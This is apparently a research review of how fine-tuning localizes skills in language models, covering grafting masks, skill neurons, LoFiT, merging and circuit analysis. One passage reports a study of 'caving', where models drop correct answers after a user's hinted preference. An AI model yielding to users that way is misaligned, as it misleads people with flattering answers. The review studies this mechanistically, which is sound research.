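In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used regions to train a small Qwen3 model on 1.4 million instructions in sequence. They sorted the instructions into six kinds of thinking, such as remembering, analysing and creating. For each kind, they measured each weight's average gradient size while the model classified instructions of that kind, and selected the weights with the largest values. A separate classifier then assigned each training example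 to one region, and only that region's weights changed.

The method had the highest average over five tests, at 38.9%, against 38.2% for the next best method and 24.2% for ordinary full fine-tuning. It did not come first on any one test. Results on the Chinese knowledge test CMMLU are hard to interpret because the starting model scored only 0.02%. Each question has four options, so a score that low probably reflects answers in the wrong format. Without CMMLU, the method's average is still the highest, at 41.4% against 38.6% for the next best.

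Its regions also protected an existing skill. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 66.9% to 39.3%, while training by region left it at 67.6%. Training random regions preserved the score equally well, but those models learned little and averaged 26.0% on the five tests, slightly below the starting model.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the failure of random regions supports their way of choosing weights. However, they used the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for every method. Adewuyi and colleagues needed a rate of $10^{-4}$ or more before random subsets matched full training, so the weights in Jiang's random regions may have changed too little. The argument for location is also incomplete because the gradients show which weights affect the classification of an instruction, and these are not necessarily the weights that help the model carry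 it out.

### What successful merging shows about location

Consensus merging discards weights that matter to only one task, while stitching keeps them, yet both improve on task arithmetic. These results suggest that merging doesn't reveal where skills are stored.

Mask density explains much of the conflict. He et al. found that TALL-masks select at least a quarter of the weights at the usual settings. If eight masks each selected a random 35% of the weights, about 83% of the weights would be in two or more masks. Consensus merging would then keep most of the summed update and remove only the least shared part. With eight random 1% masks, only about 0.3% of the weights would be in two or more.

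He et al. ran Consensus merging with 1% masks and got 51.8% on the vision tasks, little better than the 48.4% that Wang et al. report for CLIP without fine-tuning. He et al. conclude that TALL-masks are bad at finding small regions. But Consensus merging keeps only the weights that at least two tasks' masks select, which would discard nearly everything even if the 1% masks were good.

The successful rules all limit how much the other tasks' changes disturb each task. The losses in *Localize-and-Stitch* show how much disturbance remains. On the language tasks, the separate models average 81.1%, their individual grafts 80.4% and the stitched model 75.9%. Selecting the regions therefore lowers the average by 0.7 points, and combining them lowers it by another 4.5. On the vision tasks, the drops are 1.0 and 9.6 points. Since most pairs of language masks overlap very little, much of the loss probably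 comes from tasks disturbing each other through changes to different weights, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

That experiment and the stitched vision models used the same eight tasks. When a separate eighth of the network was trained for each task, merging lowered performance by 21 points. When each region was only 1% of the network, the drop was less than half as large, even though some regions overlapped. The researchers also chose the regions in different ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that small regions help largely because they bring fewer unrelated changes into the merged model, and not only because they overlap less.

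He and colleagues tested the effect of overlap directly by merging QNLI and MNLI models using regions of increasing size. Performance fell as the overlap grew, but larger regions also add more changes outside the overlap, so the test doesn't separate the two possible causes.

Successful stitching requires regions that are sufficient for their tasks, but other sufficient regions might merge just as well. He and colleagues got a language average of 76.3% when they stitched regions found with Panigrahi and colleagues' search, and 75.9% with their own masks, even though their own masks made better individual grafts. To separate the effect of location from that of size, researchers could find several sufficient regions of equal size for each task and merge them in different combinations. If all the combinations worked about equally well, the exact location of each region would matter little for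 merging.

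## Skill neurons and what their activations show

Grafting, sparse training and merging all identify a skill by the weights that changed. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for skills in a network whose weights had not changed. In RoBERTa-base, the activation of one feed-forward neuron could separate positive film reviews from negative ones with 91.6% accuracy, close to the whole model's 91.8%. They call these "skill neurons" and argue that they mostly arise in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning may connect an answer to a feature the network already has, and the weights it changes may lie outside these neurons.

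### Scoring a neuron

Prompt tuning adapts a model by placing extra vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the input and training only those. Wang and colleagues trained 127 vectors of 768 numbers each. The model gave its answer by filling a blank with a word such as "Positive" or "Negative". Attention carries information from the review to the prompt positions, so a neuron's activation there depends on the review. To score a neuron, they did the following:

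1. At each prompt position, average the neuron's activation over the training examples and use the average as a threshold.
2. On separate examples, predict one label above the threshold and the other below it. Call the accuracy $A$.
3. Take the larger of $A$ and $1-A$, because a neuron that is reliably low for favourable reviews is just as informative.
4. Keep the best score at any prompt position, then average these best scores over five separately trained prompts.

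Here are six invented reviews and one neuron's activation at one prompt position. The mean is 0.4.

| Review | True label | Activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 0.9 | Favourable |
| 2 | Favourable | 0.8 | Favourable |
| 3 | Favourable | 0.3 | Hostile |
| 4 | Hostile | 0.2 | Hostile |
| 5 | Hostile | 0.1 | Hostile |
| 6 | Hostile | 0.1 | Hostile |

The neuron classifies five of the six correctly, or 83%. If no other position does better, 83% is its score for this prompt. If its best score with a second prompt is 67%, its average over the two is 75%. A threshold of 0.25 would have classified all six correctly, so the score can understate what a neuron encodes.

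For tasks with three labels, Wang and colleagues split the problem into two yes-or-no questions, took the best neuron for each, and trained a small classifier on those two neurons' activations.

### How well the neurons predict

The table gives accuracy on seven tasks, including Tweet, which tests sentiment. The researchers reduced the two topic tasks, AG News and DBpedia, to two topics each. The last three columns are controls, where the researchers searched for the best neurons using random prompt vectors, an ordinary written prompt, or a network with random weights.

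| Task | Whole model | Skill neurons | Random prompt | Written prompt | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| IMDb | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 60.9 |

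RoBERTa-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so the search covers 4.7 million pairs of neuron and prompt position, and some neurons will always look good by luck. But with the 13,470 validation examples for SST-2, luck alone would raise the best pair's accuracy to only about 52%.

The skill neurons closely matched the whole model except on Tweet. The random network scored 48.3% on Tweet in every trial, probably by always giving the most common label, so the skill neurons' 56.0% is a small improvement over that score.

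### Noise, pruning and transfer

Wang and colleagues then added random noise to the activations, starting with the highest-scoring neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed neurons in random order. Accuracy on Tweet also fell more when they disturbed the neurons that scored highest for SST-2 or IMDb than when they disturbed those for other kinds of task. Neuron rankings were more similar between tasks of the same type, especially in the higher layers.

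The neurons did not depend much on the answer words. When the researchers used random words as labels, the rankings of neurons from different sets of words had an average correlation of 0.87. They also argue that skill neurons do not simply respond to keywords, because the words most and least related to the best SST-2 neuron convey no sentiment. That reason is doubtful, since the least related words include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all of which could appear in a bad review.

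For pruning, they kept the top 2% of neurons in the upper nine layers active, roughly 550 neurons, and froze the rest at their average activations. A frozen neuron adds only a constant, which can become part of a bias. This left 66.6% of the model's weights and made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. After prompt tuning on the pruned model, accuracy was 89.3% on SST-2 (a loss of 2.5 points), 81.0% on QNLI (a loss of 4.7) and 70.0% on MNLI (a loss of 6.8). A model that kept a random 2% would have been a useful control, because a trained prompt may be able to use many different sets of neurons.

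Skill neurons also helped predict whether a prompt trained for one task would work on another. An earlier measure compared all the neurons that two prompts activate. Restricting this comparison to the top 20% of the target task's skill neurons raised its average correlation with actual transfer from 0.53 to 0.71.

### Did pretraining create them?

Prompt tuning leaves every weight fixed, so a skill neuron's weights come from pretraining. But the neuron may not have distinguished the labels before prompt tuning. The 127 prompt vectors contain about 97,500 trained numbers, roughly as many as the smaller BERT has biases, and training only biases is enough to learn many tasks. A trained prompt could therefore create much of the distinction by changing the neuron's inputs.

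The controls suggest that how much of the neurons' ability existed before prompt training varies by task. Neurons in the pretrained network separate news topics with 96.0% accuracy even with a random prompt, compared with 62.7% for a random network, so that feature clearly existed already. On SST-2, accuracy is 83.3% with a written prompt. On MNLI, most of what the best neurons distinguish appears only after prompt training. Their accuracy is only about 40% with random and written prompts, where guessing gives 33%, and rises to 74.7% with the trained prompt.

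Wang and colleagues also disturbed the same neurons in models trained with adapters or BitFit, and this again hurt performance more than disturbing random neurons did, so different ways of tuning rely on some of the same neurons. But adapters and BitFit don't change the matrices that define the neurons, which means they couldn't have created a new skill neuron the way full fine-tuning might.

A drop in performance after disturbing a neuron is also weak evidence that the neuron serves a specific skill. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* describes an extremely small set of neurons that are highly active across many tasks and whose removal makes the model collapse. These neurons are largely established in pretraining. Wang and colleagues' comparison between related and unrelated tasks is therefore more informative than their comparison with random neurons.

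In theory, fine-tuning can build new features as well as reuse existing ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses small networks whose output weights learn much faster than their hidden weights. If pretraining has left some hidden neurons almost unused, fine-tuning at first changes only those neurons and can learn a new feature while the old ones stay intact. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, whereas the number needed to learn the same model from scratch grows with the number of features.

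### A changed weight can be somewhere else

Let $a$ be a neuron's activation, which its incoming weights determine, and $V$ its outgoing weights. If $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours one answer over the other, the neuron's direct effect on the answer is

$$a\,(V \cdot u).$$

How well the neuron predicts the label depends on $a$ alone, so it can be a perfect predictor with no direct effect.

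Suppose a pretrained neuron has an activation of 1 for favourable reviews and 0 for hostile ones, but $V \cdot u = 0$. Fine-tuning then changes one outgoing weight so that $V \cdot u = 1$. The neuron's score is 100% before and after fine-tuning. Grafting the changed weight restores the skill, but the incoming weights that detect favourable reviews are not part of the weight update. Fine-tuning could instead keep all of the neuron's weights unchanged and change a weight in a later layer that is applied to its output.

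The predictive neuron can also come after the changed weights. Panigrahi and colleagues' grafting regions in RoBERTa-base lie mainly in the middle layers for most tasks, whereas Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, found that the most predictive neurons tend to lie in the upper layers. Some upper-layer neurons may therefore reflect a decision made in earlier layers, though the evidence is only suggestive because the two results come from different kinds of training. A direct comparison would be fairly easy, since the grafting and neuron experiments from 2022 and 2023 share a model and several tasks. One could score the neurons in the pretrained model, then check whether the grafting region's weights feed into the most predictive ones, belong to them, or take input from them.

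### Prediction without influence

Researchers had already found this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a probe can recover a linguistic property even from a model that cannot use the property for its task. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that the information individual neurons encode also differs from the information the model uses.

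The noise experiments partly answer this objection, since disturbing skill neurons lowers accuracy. But they disturb neurons in groups, so they cannot show that every highly predictive neuron matters. Ackermann and Ohmer set activations to zero instead of adding noise, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a neuron's activation may never normally be zero, so performance can fall for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Its experiments use the neuron's activation from another input as the replacement, and also test the neurons on tasks other than the one used to select them.

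*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes removing neurons before training, which tests whether the model needs them to learn a task, from removing them afterwards, which tests whether it needs them to use what it has learned. After training, removing neurons associated with the doer of an action lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, so neurons of the same type can differ greatly in importance even between two sizes of the same model.

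Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found that changing selected neurons steered a probe's answers more reliably than the model's own. They gave language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits each one described. Pushing the neurons to extreme values moved the probe's answer to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The model's own answers shifted by at most about 50%, and often towards other traits as well, even though the researchers changed the top 30% of neurons.

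*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) avoids part of the problem by choosing neurons by their effect on the output instead of by their activation. Probes built on these effects reached their best accuracy with at most 256 neurons on most tasks, but needed more for factual questions.

### Adversarial inputs

Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the skill-neuron search in RoBERTa-base and in T5-base, which has separate parts for processing input and generating text. They then tested the tuned models on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small edits that make them harder to classify.

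| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

In T5, the neurons that best predicted the labels of ordinary examples also tended to be the best predictors on adversarial ones, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlations were close to zero. Suppressing the neurons found on ordinary QQP or QNLI data lowered adversarial accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did in T5, but not in RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial examples.

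The link is weak. T5's rankings were also stable on SST-2, where its accuracy fell below chance. Its 59.2% accuracy on QQP is about what it would get by always choosing the more common label, which makes up 59% of the adversarial set. QNLI is the only task where T5 clearly did better than guessing. The adversarial examples were also designed to fool models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which alone could explain T5's advantage.

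On the adversarial sets, almost all neurons predicted the labels better than the model did. Ackermann and Ohmer conclude that some neurons may be highly predictive even though the model doesn't rely on them, which is the objection to inferring a neuron's function from its activations.

### LoFiT: choosing attention heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, used activations to decide where to train. They freeze the model and first learn factors that scale each attention head's output, with a penalty that keeps most of the factors small. They select the heads with the largest factors, discard the factors and train one offset vector for each selected head:

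$$z \leftarrow z + v.$$

Here $z$ is the head's output and $v$ is the offset, which is the same for every input and token. Applying this to 3% of the heads in Llama 2-7B requires training about 4,100 numbers.

Yin and colleagues tested three models on truthfulness, family relationships and reasoning from altered facts, with at most 500 training examples per task. Average accuracy rose from about 38% without training to 73.4% with offsets on selected heads. Offsets on randomly chosen heads reached 69.4%, about 89% of the gain. Selection helps, but most of the improvement does not depend on which heads are chosen, as with random subsets of weights.

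The choice of heads mattered most for truthfulness. Using heads selected for another task lowered truthfulness scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B it was sometimes worse than using random heads. The family task worked about as well with heads from other tasks. Yin and colleagues also measured how repeatable the selection was, which has rarely been done for weight masks. Two random seeds gave nearly the same heads for one task. Different tasks shared less than a third of their heads, though the overlap expected by chance was only about 3%.

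But repeatable selection does not show that the chosen heads perform the skill. The output matrix turns each offset into a constant addition to the residual stream, regardless of what the head has computed, so *LoFiT* finds places where adding a constant helps. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends the approach by jointly learning which components to edit, whether to add or multiply, and by how much.

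The offsets also work when the model writes its own answers. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-7B's combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 33.1 to 58.9, compared with 56.6 for LoRA.

### Generation and reasoning

Wang and colleagues' score requires a label for each input, but open-ended generation has no such labels. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues replaced the label with any number that can be calculated for an example, such as the model's loss, and looked for neurons whose activations correlate with that number. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, they found neurons that distinguish spatial reasoning from metaphor in generated question-and-answer pairs.

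In multiple-choice arithmetic, the method uncovered a shortcut. One neuron had especially low activations on multiplication problems where the last digit alone was enough to identify the answer. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, and only one option did. The neuron may detect the feature that makes these questions easy, whether or not the model uses the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as correlational and leave causal tests to future work.

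*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier causal work in which removing a sparse set of neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact. Those neurons respond to different numerical patterns and together form a "bag of heuristics", so a set of neurons can be necessary for arithmetic without implementing a single procedure.

*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. A probe could identify the academic subject of a question with more than 85% accuracy. The paper also measured each feed-forward neuron's average activity in four subject areas, but none of the models' 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its total in one area. When the categories were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, about 1% of neurons did. Zeroing the 2%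 of neurons most selective for one of these four categories greatly increased the model's loss on that category and barely affected its loss on the others.

Subject neurons were somewhat specific to their subject. On average, zeroing them lowered scores by 12 to 18 points on their own subject and 3 to 8 on the others, so Armstrong and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the damage as flat. They attribute the difference between subjects and languages to pretraining, because languages use largely different tokens while biology and physics questions share most of theirs.

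Zeroing the neurons selected for code also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, whose problems are written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons. Smaller differences in that test are unreliable, since zeroing random neurons raised one model's score by 5 points. But the drop from zeroing code neurons appeared in all three models, so neurons that respond mainly to one kind of text can be important for another.

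Training a skill may require more neurons than reading an answer from a network, for which one neuron may be enough. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, ranked neurons by gradients on a task's data and fine-tuned only the top ones. Performance on the trained task peaked when they fine-tuned 70% of the task-specific neurons for classification and 50% for generation.

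## Weight masks compared with circuit discovery

A grafting mask selects fine-tuning changes that are enough to restore a skill. Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour on chosen inputs, whether those parts got their weights in pretraining or fine-tuning. The two methods can therefore identify different parts of the same model. In several recent studies, the main components of a circuit stayed the same through fine-tuning even though the model's behaviour changed greatly.

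### Activation patching and edges

Activation patching compares two runs of one model on different inputs. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used it to study entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the", so the right next word is "apple". A second prompt has other boxes, objects and questions. The researchers copy an attention head's output from the second run into the first and measure how the probability of "apple" changes:

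$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the score is −0.75. They used a version called path patching, in which the copied value reaches only one later component. This shows where the head sends its information.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that produces the same output in both runs gets a score near zero, even if the model could not answer without it.

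The residual stream lets researchers divide a model into connections as well as components. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so one component's contribution to another's input counts as a separate edge. Cutting an edge replaces that contribution and leaves the component's other connections intact. A formula in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) gives 32,491 edges for a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

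Testing every edge separately is slow. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, estimate each edge's effect from gradients instead:

$$\text{score} \approx \left|\,(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k}\mathcal{L}\,\right|,$$

where $e$ is the activation that the edge carries and the gradient is an average over $m = 5$ points between its two values. This has the same form as $\tau_i g_i$, the product behind the search for a grafting mask. Both multiply a difference by a gradient, but here the difference is between two inputs, and in grafting it is between two sets of weights.

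One can also learn an edge mask, which gives each edge a value between zero and one. Training adjusts these values so that the remaining circuit reproduces the model's answers with as few edges as possible. The usual test is faithfulness, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's.

| Method | What changes | What replaces it | Inputs | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight grafting | Chosen weights, for all tokens | Fine-tuned values | A whole test set | Task accuracy |
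| Dynamic weight grafting | Chosen components, at chosen tokens | Fine-tuned weights | Sentences with known word positions | Rank of the right word |
| Activation patching | An activation | Its value on another prompt | Pairs of prompts | Probability of the answer |
| Cross-model patching | An activation | Its value in another model | The same prompt for both models | Task accuracy |
| Edge circuit discovery | Connections | Values from another prompt, an average or zero | Prompts for one behaviour | Faithfulness |

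Only weight grafting, dynamic weight grafting and cross-model patching compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary patching and edge discovery use one model at a time, so a circuit they find may consist largely of weights that fine-tuning never changed.

### Dynamic weight grafting

Nief and colleagues argue that patching is a poor way to find where fine-tuned knowledge enters a computation, because it can overwrite what earlier components contributed. Suppose earlier layers add 3 units of evidence for the right answer to the residual stream, and layer 20 adds 2. Replacing the whole stream after layer 20 removes all 5 units, so it can't show how many came from layer 20. Restoring layer 20's pretrained weights keeps the 3 earlier units and removes only what its fine-tuned weights add. Patching only layer 20's output would also keep the 3 units, but the replacement would come from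 a run in which the layer may have received a different input.

In dynamic weight grafting, component $c$ uses these weights at token $t$:

$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0,\\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1. \end{cases}$$

The program stores each token's keys and values. Later tokens can therefore read the results of fine-tuned weights while using pretrained weights themselves.

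Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights (Llama 3.2, Gemma 1.1, Pythia and GPT-2 XL) on facts about films. In one dataset the films were invented but the actors were real, in another both were invented, and in a third real films had shuffled casts. Each dataset contained 1,000 films and about 10,000 short articles and questions. In a typical test, the model had to complete "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

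They first switched all the weights together to their fine-tuned values at chosen tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly matched full fine-tuning in all four models. They infer two pathways. In "enrichment", the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing the first actor's name, and pretrained weights can retrieve it later. In "recall", the fine-tuned weights at the last token retrieve the co-star from a name that only pretrained weights have processed. One pathway was enough for some models and sentences. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama, and GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment.

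The test for necessity used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at those two places. Accuracy was near zero in every model, so at least one of the two pathways is needed, though not necessarily both. When only the last token kept its pretrained weights, accuracy was near zero in three models but much higher in GPT-2 XL, which can evidently retrieve the fact earlier in the sentence.

The researchers then used the "reversal curse" to divide the recall pathway into components. A model trained only on "A starred in a movie with B" usually fails to complete "B starred in a movie with". They trained a task model on one direction of each fact and a relation model on both. The task model had learned the form of the sentences but not the reversed facts in the test, so copying parts of the relation model into it showed which parts supplied those facts.

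In Gemma and Llama, copying only the attention output matrices and feed-forward layers at the last token worked almost as well as copying all the attention weights and the feed-forward layers. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Nief and colleagues conclude that these matrices learn to trigger retrieval in the late feed-forward layers. When they started from the plain pretrained model, recall also needed attention weights trained on the task's form, though not necessarily on the fact itself, at both the first actor's name and the last token.

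An earlier study by Geva and colleagues found that disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling feed-forward layers did. This is compatible with the grafting results, because a graft leaves the old attention working, while disabling attention also blocks information that the model could already move before fine-tuning.

The two pathways also appeared when Gemma learned from 20 Wikipedia articles and rewritten versions of them, but each was weaker alone. Each was also weaker when the researchers trained with a tenth of the learning rate and mixed in other text, so heavy training on repetitive sentences may create some of the redundancy between the pathways. Because the position experiments switch all the weights at a token, they show at which tokens the model uses its fine-tuned weights but not how few of those weights it needs.

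### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that reproduced the full model's 66% accuracy on the box task. They kept every feed-forward layer and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which track entities with 82% accuracy, the same 72 heads alone scored 73% and 72%. Their faithfulness, the share of the full model's accuracy they recovered, was 89% and 88%.

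As with grafts, dividing by the full model's score includes what the model could already do before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 16 points, and the original circuit accounts for 6 or 7 of them, about two fifths of the gain. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the fine-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Most of the improvement depended on heads outside the original circuit.

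The circuit's heads also kept their roles. Some pass on the position of the right object, and others retrieve the object itself. Copying the outputs of the retrieving heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. But a head's output depends on every changed weight before it, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the retrieving heads' own weights. Grafting only those weights into Llama-7B would test whether it did.

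Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. On one test, DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4%. Gupta and Gupta ranked all 336 attention heads by the effect of disabling each one, separately for the starting model and for versions trained in six ways. Every trained model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. A memory task shared none of these heads. "Pre-existing" here means present in the instruction-tuned starting model, and the same machinery may not be present in the base model.

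A fine-tuned model can also retain a capability it no longer shows. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared one more time than a, so a model could count a and add one. After fine-tuning on such data with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a. Jain and colleagues call the removed part a "wrapper", a small change on top of an intact capability. With a higher learning rate and no such shortcut, fine-tuning altered the attention pattern.

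They found similar persistence in models that write short stories. After the models were fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists, 30 steps of retraining brought twists back in 44% to 88% of stories. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists reached 31%.

Other studies report larger changes. Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its components. Part of that difference comes from how changes are counted, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. The circuits found before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. The pretrained model got only 18.3% of sums with numbers up to 300 right, so a faithful circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers.

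Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits throughout fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the distance between two circuits by adding up the absolute changes in every edge's effect:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i \to j} \bigl|\,I_{ij}^{\text{after}} - I_{ij}^{\text{before}}\,\bigr|.$$

Attention changed far more than the feed-forward layers, even on a task the model already did with over 85% accuracy. The measure also rises if the same circuit gets stronger, though Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning replaced many important components as well. Noise may explain some of the measured change, because circuits from two random samples of the same data agreed less for attention than for the feed-forward layers. Attention circuits would therefore appear to change more even if fine-tuning had no effect.

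The studies that found stable circuits mostly compared the strongest heads or tested whether an old circuit still worked, while those that found large changes counted every edge. A model could produce both results by keeping its few most important heads and rearranging many weaker connections.

### Do the changed weights lie inside the circuit?

Fine-tuning slightly changes some weights in almost any circuit, so the useful question is whether the circuit contains the changes that matter for the new behaviour. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this for "caving", their term for when a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B".

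In three of the five models the researchers tested, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of such switches, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The researchers then copied the base model's query and output weights for the main heads into an aligned model. This should have reduced caving if alignment had built it into those weights, but caving hardly changed. To check that copying weights can affect caving, they also copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into the base model, and caving rose.

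So those heads matter to the behaviour, but the changes fine-tuning made to their query and output weights do not. The main tests did not alter the heads' other weights, so fine-tuning's changes to those could still matter. Changes outside the circuit can also make the model use it. Adding a fixed vector at one early layer made the base model cave on 87% of test items in chat format, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model, though the base model also got fewer questions right without a hint.

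The same team compared DPO models with their later reinforcement-learned versions, which responded more strongly to hints. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers, just below the circuit's first heads, moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way from one version to the other. Each of twenty random sets of six layers moved it less than 30% of the way. In one model, earlier random sets had done as well as the middle layers when they included the layer with the model's main output head, so the team excluded that layer from the later controls. Attention patterns depend on incoming activations as well as on weights, so the swap doesn't identify the changed weights either.

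The circuit also depends on the inputs used to find it. Gupta and colleagues report that it plays only a modest role when models answer in their own words. A grafting mask learned from multiple-choice questions could have the same limitation, so it is worth testing on other formats.

None of these studies learned a grafting mask and traced a circuit in the same model. With both, researchers could check whether more of the mask's weights belong to the circuit's components than expected by chance. They could then graft the mask's weights inside the circuit and those outside it separately, to see which group restores more of the skill.

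### Could the search build its own solution?

Because a mask search is itself a form of training, it might assemble a solution that the fine-tuned model never used. The speech study gives a measure of this risk. Wei and colleagues applied DiscoGP, a method that masks weights and edges together, to two pretrained speech encoders, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. Its mask removes the unselected weights, as in pruning, instead of returning them to earlier values. The training objective has three parts:

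$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{completeness}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The fidelity term rewards a circuit that gives the right outputs. The completeness term rewards a mask when everything it leaves out performs at chance. The sparsity term keeps the circuit small.

The control was a search for circuits in networks with random weights. The table gives test accuracy. The full encoder is the unmasked pretrained network with a trained classifier on top. The last two columns describe the pretrained circuit.

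| Task and encoder | Full encoder | Pretrained circuit | Random-network circuit | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels, HuBERT | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Consonants, HuBERT | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Consonants, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Keywords, HuBERT | 97.8 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
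| Keywords, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 2.7% | 1.6% |

Wei and colleagues emphasize that circuits from pretrained networks outperform those from random networks, which shows that pretraining contributed something. But guessing among the 15 vowels would give only about 7% accuracy, while the circuit in a random network achieves about 86% of what HuBERT's circuit does. On Wav2Vec 2.0, the random network's circuit even outperforms the full pretrained encoder. They acknowledge that the search adds some capacity to adapt, much as fine-tuning does. When a circuit outperforms the model it came from, the search has probably built part of the solution.

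A sparse graft gives the search less freedom. The search can only choose between two values for each weight, usually very close together, and the smallest grafts change one weight in ten thousand. This makes the search less likely to produce a solution that fine-tuning didn't, but nobody has measured by how much. To measure the search's own contribution, researchers could run it on a shuffled update and on an update of similar size from an unrelated task.

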